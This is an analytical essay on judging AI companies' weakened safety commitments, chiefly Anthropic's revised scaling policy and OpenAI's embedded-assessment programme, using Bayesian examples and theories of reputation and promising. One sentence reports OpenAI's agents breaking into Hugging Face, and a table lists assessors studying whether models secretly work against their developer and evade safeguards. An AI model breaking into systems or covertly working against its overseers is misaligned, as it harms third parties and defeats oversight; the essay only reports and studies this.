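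In the forum discussion, someone suggested a table that would rate a broken promise as better than no promise but worse than a kept one. The person tracking the policies thought this was progress but doubted that it went far enough. In their view, almost all the commitments were so weak or vague that a company could comply with its own policy and still be unsafe, so assessors would do better to look at how prepared the company was.

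### Three assessments

Williams and Freund's review of version 3.0 illustrates the content-only view. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that admits the risk is too high and defends deployment anyway would provoke a much weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause.

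They became more positive as they read more closely. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it decided to proceed with a model, which no other frontier developer does in a structured way. It also promised a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost. They thought Anthropic had two alternatives to the revision. It could have kept the pause commitment and paused, falling behind its rivals, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. They preferred a company that was honest about its constraints, but their final verdict depended on how Anthropic carries out the policy and whether other companies use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

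They gave no scores. Their reasoning drew on how they expected Anthropic to act, not on its motive. The loss of the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. That is a judgement about credibility, which nobody could make from the text alone.

Stelling and colleagues stayed much closer to the documents. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic's policy, in the version before 3.0, scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores can't all be due to an impossible standard.

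The researchers measured whether commitments were present and how firm they were, scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". For this reason, they lowered the scores of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on several criteria covering outside checks, incident handling and information sharing. In February 2025, xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may notify them. xAI's overall score was 16%.

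A draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds, which the August version left out. Grok 4, released in July, had performed above the draft thresholds in tests of hacking ability, so it would be easy to suspect a motive for the change. Stelling and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but they don't consider motive in their scoring. xAI would have lost the same marks for the weaker wording if it had made the changes to correct an honest mistake.

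The drawback of this method is that it assumes every company will keep its commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing its results. The researchers acknowledge that a company that writes good commitments and breaks them can outscore one that is careful in practice but writes little down. They also ask companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or is just lowering its standards. That request is compatible with the content-only view, since an assessor can check whether a stated reason is good without knowing whether it was the company's real reason.

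The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, judges companies on far more than the text of their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

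The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". The phrase could describe only the effect, or it could imply that the companies moved the thresholds because they were about to reach them. Motive isn't among the kinds of evidence Axios lists. But the grades are the judgements of seven people, several of whom are openly worried about advanced AI, and a suspicion about motive could affect a letter grade without readers being able to tell. A SaferAI score is easier to trace to a particular sentence in a framework.

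Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a disagreement about which safeguards should count, and people can debate it without discussing anyone's motives.

The index's grades don't support the complaint that companies which promise less get off lightly, since DeepSeek and Mistral failed and Anthropic got the highest grade. The Axios headline does support the complaint, because only a company that has made a pledge can retreat from it.

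### OpenAI's promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day. He called it an excellent idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Reporter.gr, *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*). According to the Portuguese news report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026), the evaluators would have continuous access, and Altman promised more details soon.

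The phrase "employee-level access" is vague, but there are reasonable ways to make it more precise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, takes it to mean access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, said in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

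OpenAI supplied the details of its side gradually. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted on 22 September that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. A week later OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, under which developers are to have an independent auditor check their internal controls (CityNews, *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI set out the programme itself on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

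Four organisations are taking part. The following details come from thezvi, who compared the programme with the pledge, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026):

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months. OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold some information |
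| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks. No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |

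Anyone can compare the programme with Altman's pledge without knowing his motives. The access is temporary and covers topics that OpenAI agreed to in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Few employees work under these conditions, so the programme does not deliver what Altman pledged.

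The programme could still be good, and in some ways it is. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the outside researchers who investigated spent a total of six days on site. The new assessors will have weeks or months. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and report independently to the public as well as to the company. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

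OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but they don't show that the company has done what Altman said it would. He did not make the pledge conditional on standards, though he also set no deadline. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. It is therefore more accurate to say that OpenAI hasn't yet kept the pledge than that it has broken it. An assessor could write down now what would count as keeping it, such as permanent access and a free choice of whom to interview, and check again in a year.

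Anyone can compare the terms with the pledge and see how they differ, whatever the motives of OpenAI or its critics. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to back out of quietly. thezvi gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says instead that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, citing the company's remark that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The critics' motives are also open to question. Korbak may resent losing his job, although he had been the technical contact for outside evaluators and knew how such work went. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

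### Where the text leaves a choice

Theories about OpenAI's motive help predict what it will do next. A company backing out of a promise probably won't widen the access next year, while one running an honest pilot probably will. But the terms published in November are the same in both cases.

The main limit of the content-only view is that when a text leaves a decision to the company, an assessor can't work out its consequences without forecasting how the company will decide. Under Apollo's agreement, for example, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. That could mean two missing figures or a report with most of its evidence gone. Readers will be able to tell afterwards which happened, because Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but anyone assessing the agreement today has to guess.

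The effect can be large. Suppose Alder and Birch, with their identical frameworks, each consider releasing 10 models that are too dangerous. If Alder's leaders would stop nine of them and Birch's would stop only one, Alder would release one dangerous model and Birch would release nine.

Stelling and colleagues mark down discretion for every company. This is a fair way to compare documents, but as an estimate of danger it would overstate the risk from Alder and understate the risk from Birch. Reading every "may" as "won't" would be no better, since companies have some good reasons for wanting discretion. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a field in which nobody yet knows which practices work, at least if the framework is meant to help the company learn. They are more critical of it when outsiders want to use the framework to hold the company to account.

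The remaining option is to forecast each company's behaviour separately. Supporters of the content-only view can accept this, because a forecast is about consequences. They can start with each company's record, but these records are short. The oldest framework dates from 2023, and developers have rarely had to choose in public between a written commitment and a major launch. An assessor who cares only about consequences would therefore be unwise to ignore good evidence of motive. If internal messages showed that OpenAI had restricted the interviews to hide failures, for instance, readers of Apollo's first report should expect more of the evidence to be missing.

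## How bad faith changes the credibility of the remaining commitments

On the credibility view, an assessor uses a company's reason for weakening one commitment to infer what kind of company it is, and then to predict how it will treat its other commitments. Someone can reason this way without thinking that the motive made the new text worse or the revision wrong.

Either step can fail, because reliable companies may have the motive almost as often as unreliable ones, or because the kind of company may make no difference to the commitment in question. Simple arithmetic shows how much each step matters.

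### An example with two kinds of company

Suppose there are only two kinds of AI company. Steadfast companies keep a costly commitment 90% of the time, and opportunists keep it 30% of the time. An assessor who knows little about a particular company gives it a 60% chance of being steadfast. The credibility of its costly commitments is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. All the numbers in this example are invented.

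The company now weakens one commitment. Say that a steadfast company would do this with probability 0.2 and an opportunist with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the company is steadfast:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 are steadfast and 40 are opportunists. Twelve of the steadfast companies and 28 of the opportunists weaken a commitment, so 12 of the 40 companies that weaken one, or 30%, are steadfast. Credibility therefore falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 before the assessor considers the motive.

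Suppose the assessor next finds evidence, such as an internal memo, that the stated reason was a pretext. Assume that among companies that weaken a commitment, such evidence turns up for 10% of the steadfast ones, since documents can mislead, and for 50% of the opportunists. Alternatively, the company may have announced the change and its real reasons well before it needed to, to its own disadvantage. Assume that 60% of steadfast companies would do that, and 20% of opportunists.

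| What the assessor knows | Chance that the company is steadfast | Credibility of its other costly commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| It weakened a commitment | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| It weakened a commitment, and there is evidence of a pretext | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| It weakened a commitment, and was candid in advance at some cost | 0.56 | 0.64 |

On these numbers, evidence about the motive matters almost as much as the weakening itself. After the same revision, the assessor ends up at either 0.35 or 0.64, depending on that evidence.

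Evidence has this effect only if it turns up much more often with one kind of company than with the other, and accusations usually don't. If commentators allege greed after 80% of the revisions by steadfast companies and 90% of those by opportunists, an allegation lowers credibility only from 0.48 to 0.47. An assessor who lowers it to 0.35 because of a hostile article is giving a suspicion as much weight as a memo.

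If finding a pretext would lower the credibility of the remaining commitments, then searching properly and finding none must raise it, in this case to 0.56. Some critics would infer bad faith from a damning record, but also from a clean one, which they would take as proof that the company hides things well. The record can't be their reason for that verdict, because they would reach it whatever the record contained.

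Candour about weakening one commitment makes the remaining ones more credible only if an opportunist would be reluctant to copy it. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 brought it a wave of bad headlines, which would give an opportunist some reason to stay quiet. thezvi thanked the company for the announcement, and thought that breaking a commitment openly in advance showed more integrity than breaking it silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release. But Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated widely for at least three months. People outside the company who relied on the old policy learned of the change much later. However, thezvi had confirmation that the board approved the revision only "very recently", so until then Anthropic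 had no final decision to disclose.

### Reputation as a bet on what kind of firm it is

Economists have used this kind of reasoning to explain why firms build reputations. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a monopolist, such as a chain of shops, that faces possible competitors one after another. Each decides whether to enter the market. If one enters, the monopolist can fight, which costs both of them money, or give way.

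The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that if everybody knows the monopolist loses money by fighting, its threats are worthless. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, because there is nobody left to frighten, so the last competitor enters. Since the last competitor will enter anyway, the monopolist has no reason to fight the second-last either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first.

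Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it benefits from fighting. A weak monopolist can now fight early competitors to look strong, and competitors who foresee this stay away. In their example, nobody enters while more than ten competitors remain, even if the chance that the monopolist is strong is one in a thousand.

An opportunist among AI companies is in a similar position to the weak monopolist. It gives something up now by keeping a commitment, and people trust it more later, so its good record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, using numbers from Kreps and Wilson's example, that competitors start by giving the monopolist a 10% chance of being strong. While five or more competitors remain, a weak monopolist would always fight any that entered, so a fight leaves the estimate at 10%. When three remain, a weak monopolist would fight only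 one time in three, so a fight raises the estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 25%.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. People in the models can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a record of reliable behaviour, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting the trust it earned them. An AI company might gain most from exploiting that trust when it launches a model far ahead of its rivals, which could also be when a safety commitment matters most. An assessor could not infer much about how the company would act then from several years of kept promises about smaller matters.

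A reputation is also easy to lose in Kreps and Wilson's model. A strong monopolist never gives way, so competitors take a single surrender as proof of weakness, and nothing the monopolist does afterwards changes their minds. A steadfast AI company, however, will sometimes weaken a commitment for good reasons. This is why the company in the example above still had a 30% chance of being steadfast. It is also the only reason to investigate the motive, since any weakening would otherwise prove that the company was not steadfast.

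Kreps and Wilson admitted that they had chosen a model in which reputations are easily destroyed. They also suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing which unusual kinds of player to include, and noted that game theory doesn't help with that choice. The same warning applies to an example with only two kinds of company, steadfast and opportunistic.

### Commitments that both kinds would keep

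The credibility of a commitment equals the rate at which opportunistic companies keep it, plus the chance that the company is steadfast multiplied by the difference between the rates at which steadfast and opportunistic companies keep it. For the costly commitments above, that is 0.3 + 0.6 × (chance of being steadfast). If both kinds of company keep a commitment at the same rate, the motive doesn't affect its credibility. For example, if both keep it 95% of the time, its credibility is 0.95 before the weakening, after it, and after someone discovers a memo full of lies.

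Evidence of bad faith has little effect on the credibility of safeguards that a company has already installed. The company has already paid to build them, and removing them would attract attention. It still has some reason to remove them, for instance when a filter blocks harmless questions from paying customers. If steadfast companies would keep such a filter 95% of the time and opportunists 85%, evidence of a pretext would lower its credibility from 0.88 to 0.86, a change small enough for most assessors to ignore.

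Legal duties can have the same effect if the penalties for breaking them are large enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions state disclosure laws, and an assessor can expect a company subject to them to publish something whether or not it acts in good faith. But a duty to describe its practices doesn't legally bind a company to a voluntary promise to delay a launch, so its motive still matters when judging that promise.

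### Observers who saw it coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. Since he had not, he asked only that other people update and stop being surprised each time he turned out to be right.

Suppose an observer like this gives the company in the example a 5% chance of being steadfast. For this observer, the credibility of the company's costly commitments falls from 0.33 to 0.31 after the weakening, and to 0.30 after the evidence of a pretext. For a more trusting assessor, it falls from 0.66 to 0.35 over the same two steps. The two now almost agree, and nearly all of the change came from the more trusting assessor.

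A calm reaction to a weakened commitment can hide a very low opinion of the company. One commenter told Holden Karnofsky that he wasn't angry about the weakening because it was already "priced in". thezvi pointed out that a betrayal hurts less if you thought it was inevitable, but that you should then expect the company to betray you again.

Other people may have expected the weakening because they thought this particular promise was unworkable and any company would have dropped it. If steadfast companies would drop such a promise 90% of the time and opportunists 95%, the company's credibility on other matters falls only from 0.66 to 0.65. Two observers can both have expected the weakening and still disagree about whether the company will keep its other promises.

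It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky's low opinion was justified in advance. One reader searched for a published prediction that Anthropic's policy would prove empty and found none, but someone else remembered him making several such predictions in a long conversation with Anthropic staff in 2024. Yudkowsky also asks people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and not to count a promise that hasn't yet come due as evidence against him. This is reasonable for untested commitments, but it would be fairer to say beforehand what would count as a test. Otherwise, a company could keep its word for years without the cynic ever having to admit it.

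### A sincere company that won't act alone

An assessor might reject the suspicion of greed altogether and assume that Jared Kaplan and Sam Bowman, both of Anthropic, mean exactly what they say. Kaplan, who saw no sense in stopping alone, said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were "transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk, the company was committed to doing as well or better. Bowman described the revision as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage now that the prospects for policy and coordination are worse than the company had expected.

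The example then needs a third kind of company, one that is sincere but conditional. It keeps its costly commitments 90% of the time when its rivals hold back, and drops them whenever its rivals go ahead. If rivals go ahead two times out of three, this company keeps its costly commitments 30% of the time, the same rate as the opportunist. If rivals go ahead nine times out of ten, it keeps them only 9% of the time, and somebody who needs the commitment kept would be better off with the opportunist.

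Proof of good faith would therefore not restore the credibility of these commitments, because a company can act in good faith and still not be steadfast. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point when he asked Anthropic's staff when exactly the old commitments had come to depend on a favourable environment. He thought the whole purpose of a commitment was that people could rely on it in an unfavourable one. Oliver Habryka replied to Bowman that a company can't find out which firm commitments work best by trying several, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm.

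The difference between a conditional company and an opportunist still matters to anyone who wants to change how either behaves. If a treaty or law restrained every developer, the conditional company would keep its commitment, but the opportunist would look for a way around the rules. A regulator who misjudged a company's motive could therefore choose the wrong remedy.

A company whose commitment depends on what others do can also make a believable promise by stating that condition, and thezvi argued that any such company should. He thought Anthropic's earlier policy had presented the condition as an exception for emergencies. Version 3.0 is more explicit, and promises delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are equally careful. An assessor could give that promise a credibility of 0.9 while giving almost none to an unconditional promise from the same people. But the promise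 does little to protect the public if its condition is seldom met. thezvi objected that "reality does not grade on a curve", so matching the least responsible major rival would be no comfort. He expected Anthropic to do much better than that, but only because he hoped its leaders would choose to.

### The earlier understanding about the capability frontier

thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, has an argument for low credibility that needs no evidence about motives. Years before version 3.0, he says, people heard in various wordings that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In other words, it would not speed up the race by releasing models that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic later did exactly that, and people heard that it had never promised otherwise. They are now hearing the same about the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so he asks why anyone should rely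 on the commitments in the new version.

Ruben Bloom described the same pattern. In 2022, Anthropic employees justified their work to him by saying that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When that position disappeared, they pointed to the scaling policy instead, and now Anthropic has dropped that policy's central promise too.

People disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised never to release the leading model. The closest it came in writing was *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says that Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. However, the document also argues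 that safety research requires frontier models, and it describes the trade-off as a balancing act. These passages describe restraint, but none of them contains the promise.

The stronger claims come from private conversations. A forum discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, includes a summary of the allegations. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, said Dario Amodei had committed to him that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff also privately gave people in AI safety the impression that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier, although nobody has quotations. The essayist Gwern came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build leading models but release only its second-best ones. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter reported hearing from an employee that the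 company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. Another employee said he had no such impression before he joined and had understood the strategy to be much looser.

These versions differ, perhaps because Anthropic never settled on a precise commitment and its listeners filled in the details, or perhaps because Amodei or his staff told each person whatever that person found reassuring. The second explanation would be bad faith, but the accounts don't show which is right.

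It was also unclear at first whether Anthropic had pushed the frontier. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it claimed the model beat GPT-4. But according to a comparison in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a later version of GPT-4 outscored the largest Claude 3 model on every benchmark both had taken. By 2026 there was less doubt, and thezvi described Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6 as very clearly the frontier.

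In the invented example, a second weakening as informative as the first would lower the chance that the company is steadfast from 0.30 to 0.11, and its credibility from 0.48 to 0.37. That is nearly as low as the 0.35 that follows from a single weakening with evidence of a pretext. Repeated weakening can therefore reduce credibility about as much as evidence of a bad motive, and outsiders can usually observe repetition more easily than motive.

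The dispute over the earlier promise weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Someone who sees an even chance that Anthropic broke a real understanding should end up about halfway, at 0.42. The damage may also be limited to one kind of assurance. Drake Thomas thought Anthropic had followed its published policies, but that its record looked quite bad on the things people in the effective altruism movement believed it had promised for ever. If he is right, the episode is a reason to distrust private reassurances from employees more than written policies.

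### Stands that cost Anthropic something

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands despite the threatened penalties, which is evidence in its favour. thezvi gave the company "meaningful points" for standing up for what it believed in, and said these counted even for people who thought its choices unwise. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who called self-regulation a farce, also credited it for refusing while other companies were giving in.

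If steadfast companies would refuse such a demand 70% of the time and opportunists 20%, the refusal would cancel the effect of the weakening and bring credibility back to 0.66. This probably overstates the recovery, because Anthropic was defending its limits on weapons and surveillance, and it might care more about those than about delaying a model. Anthropic also refused when the consequences were immediate, and thezvi said he had more hope for a company taking a particular stand now than for a promise that it would take one later.

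One reader of his post no longer wanted to rely on such estimates. They would rather expect Anthropic to fold to the government's threats, and be pleasantly surprised if it didn't, than expect it to honour a pause commitment "and be devastated". This is partly about stakes, because two people who agree that a promise has a 60% chance of holding can still disagree about whether to rely on it if one would lose far more when it fails.

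thezvi also set a test for himself. He expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead with almost anything whenever stopping would be expensive. If it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, he wrote, he would have been wrong and would say so in public. He wrote down the condition in advance, so nobody could accuse him of inventing it later to suit a verdict. A pause like that, if Anthropic's rivals carried on in the meantime, would also be evidence that the company will sometimes bear a cost alone, which a purely conditional company would not do.

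### Whether the commitments have a common cause

Kreps and Wilson asked why anyone should infer a firm's behaviour in one market from its behaviour in another when the two markets are otherwise independent. They answered that competitors are unsure what kind of firm they face, and the same firm acts in both markets. In the example with AI companies, the assessor likewise learns about the other commitments only by judging what kind of company made them. If the pause commitment and the promise to publish Risk Reports depended on different things, the assessor could learn nothing about the reports from the reason for dropping the pause.

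An assessor can allow for doubt about this. After a weakening and evidence of a pretext, the credibility of another costly commitment depends on how likely it is to share a cause with the first:

| Chance that the two commitments share a cause | Credibility of the other commitment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0.66 |

The record so far fits more than one view. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment but kept its ASL-3 protections and added new reports, which suggests that different commitments depend on different things. But the commitments it kept are probably much less of a burden than a long pause would be, and an opportunist would have made the same choice. xAI loosened its wording on several unrelated subjects in 2025 and released Grok 4 without the model card it had committed to, which looks more like a general attitude to commitments. Two companies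 are far too few to settle the question.

The cause may also be a situation all the companies share. Yudkowsky claims that companies across the industry go back on expensive safety promises when "the bill comes due." He made an exception for one person, Demis Hassabis. By Yudkowsky's account, Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind so he could sell it to Google with an ethics board, and Google then broke its side of the bargain. If cost explains nearly every broken promise, an assessor learns little about Anthropic in particular from its motive, and should doubt expensive promises from every developer, including those that have never weakened one.

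Rob Bensinger, whom thezvi also quotes, leaned towards explaining the companies' behaviour by character. He thought he might have predicted it better by assuming that many people influenced by effective altruism were like Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his circle. He meant that they would readily rationalise broken promises with shallow utilitarian reasoning. He offered this harsh comparison as an impression from watching the companies. If it were accurate, it would make all the companies' promises less credible, even though the people involved might sincerely believe they were doing good.

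Evidence about the motive can help an assessor choose between these explanations. If Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it is unwilling to fall behind less careful rivals, then its other promises to delay are at risk for the same reason, as are any security promises that could force a delay. On thezvi's reading, Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it can't prevent the theft of its model weights, even once its models can greatly accelerate AI research. thezvi worried that without the threat of having to stop, the company would also invest too little in preventing theft. This risk would come from a sincere motive, and it would have little effect on a promise to publish a report every few months.

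The example also combines two traits that may not go together. Its opportunists are both less willing to bear costs and more likely to lie about their reasons, but a greedy company could be frank and a principled one could be secretive. thezvi judged the two traits separately. He praised Anthropic's honesty about version 3.0 but concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". For somebody who agrees with him, Anthropic's candour is a reason to believe what it reports about its models, but the credibility of its costly commitments stays at 0.48 instead of rising to 0.64.

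By the same reasoning, evidence of a pretext should most reduce trust in whatever outsiders have to take on the company's word, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards. Some of these commitments may be harder to keep than they look. A Risk Report takes little effort to publish, but an honest one could badly hurt the company when the results are bad, and outside readers might not be able to tell that it had left something out.

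## When changing a promise is a breach of good faith

A company usually owes people less when it drops a plan than when it breaks a promise. People who followed Anthropic's 2023 policy closely still disagree about which it did in February 2026. They disagree partly about facts, such as what employees told outsiders, and partly about what counts as a promise.

### Why a promise binds

In chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains promises by what they do for the person who receives them. Suppose a researcher will join a laboratory only if she can be sure it won't release a certain model untested. The director knows this, tells her it won't, and means her to rely on what he says. She understands all this, and he knows that she does. Scanlon argues that the director must then keep his word unless she releases him or he has a special justification. The obligation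 comes from deliberately giving someone an assurance they wanted, so it holds even if nobody uses the word "promise".

Scanlon also describes weaker duties for people who raise expectations without giving a full assurance. They should take care not to lead others into false expectations that will cause them significant loss. If they have done so, they should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. After a full assurance, a warning isn't enough, because the researcher wanted the model tested and a warning would only tell them that it wouldn't be.

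David Owens offers a rival account in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). He thinks people have an interest in having authority over what others do, apart from any interest in knowing what will happen. A promise gives the person who receives it some of that authority. The researcher gains the right to decide whether the director may release the model untested, and he wrongs her by ignoring this right even if she never believed him.

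If a developer keeps the power to amend its safety framework, then on Owens's account it has given away very little, perhaps only a right to insist that it follow the current text and its own amendment procedure. On Scanlon's account, the amendment clause matters because it affects what people can reasonably expect. If employees assure someone that the company will keep to the policy even when doing so hurts the company, they may create an obligation that the text alone would not.

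Neither account was designed for a document addressed to the whole world. The researcher could release the director from his promise, but it isn't clear who could have released Anthropic from its commitment.

### A lie, a broken promise, a condition and a plan

A developer might say in January that it will hold back its next model until outsiders have tested it, and then release the model untested in June.

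Its leaders may never have meant to wait. In that case, they did wrong in January by making a lying promise, which would have been a lie even if the tests had gone ahead by chance.

They may instead have meant the promise and later changed their minds. If so, they were honest when they made it, and the question is whether they had a good enough justification in June.

If a company's promise included the condition "unless a rival releases a similar model first", and a rival did, the company kept its promise. This defence works only if the condition was actually met and the company had stated it clearly enough for listeners to know how far they could rely on the promise.

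Finally, the leaders may have said only that they planned to arrange outside tests, and listeners mistook this for a promise. In that case there was no promise to break. But if the leaders noticed the misunderstanding and didn't correct it because it suited them, they acted in bad faith. If they didn't notice it but should have, they were careless.

### How firm Anthropic's policy was

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. One reader pointed out that "and/or" might allow the company to delay a release while it kept training. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the policy had separate triggers for training and for deployment.

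Hubinger is at the centre of the dispute because of another comment in the same discussion. In the exchange, which thezvi reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause or for how long. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy, and that he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes". He discloses in *RSPs are pauses done right* that he was involved in drafting the policy.

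Oliver Habryka argued to Hubinger at the time that the security conditions were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so he could not see how they would ever stop it from scaling. Hubinger agreed that this was relatively weak as a commitment to pause, but still thought there was a reasonable chance it would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. After version 3.0 came out, thezvi gave the market's estimate as about 0%.

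Habryka is now one of the main people saying that Anthropic broke a promise, so it is relevant that he publicly doubted the promise's strength when it was new. He questioned whether its conditions would ever require a pause, but he did not predict in those remarks that Anthropic would remove them.

After version 3.0, Hubinger said that people were misusing his comment. He had been answering the claim that the policy didn't specify where the lines were, which it did, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, and that people should have less faith in them now that regulation looked unlikely. Habryka replied that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they didn't, they could change the policy.

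Hubinger is right about the literal wording, but the critic had asked when Anthropic "would actually pause", which is a question about conduct. An answer to that question needed to mention the power to amend the policy, and Hubinger's did not. The exchange is good evidence that a drafter publicly described the policy as a clear commitment, but weaker evidence that anyone promised to keep it permanently.

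The rest of Habryka's evidence is his memory of private conversations. He says employees contrasted the scaling policy with the vaguer talk about not pushing the frontier, and told him he should absolutely hold Anthropic to it. At various events, employees told him they aimed to withstand state-backed hacking programmes and were ready to pause if they couldn't. The only caveat he recalls is that they would revise the policy as they learned what worked. He doesn't remember any of them saying that it depended on other companies adopting something similar.

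Holden Karnofsky gives a different history and has documents to support it. He helped METR, the testing organisation, develop the idea in 2023, and METR already suggested in its introductory post that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. He also suggested an escape clause in a 2024 paper, although the same paper described commitments under which developers would delay their models if necessary. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. He regarded the original policy as a first version and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had thought people would treat it as fixed.

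These documents show that escape clauses were part of the idea from the start, but not that Anthropic used one. Under METR's proposal, a developer should invoke the clause only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It should also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. Anthropic did none of this in February 2026, because it did not claim that the conditions had arisen. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company had to invoke its clause, but preferred what he called a principled revision. Version 3.0 therefore depends on Anthropic's general power to amend its policy, and can't be defended on the ground that a stated condition released the company.

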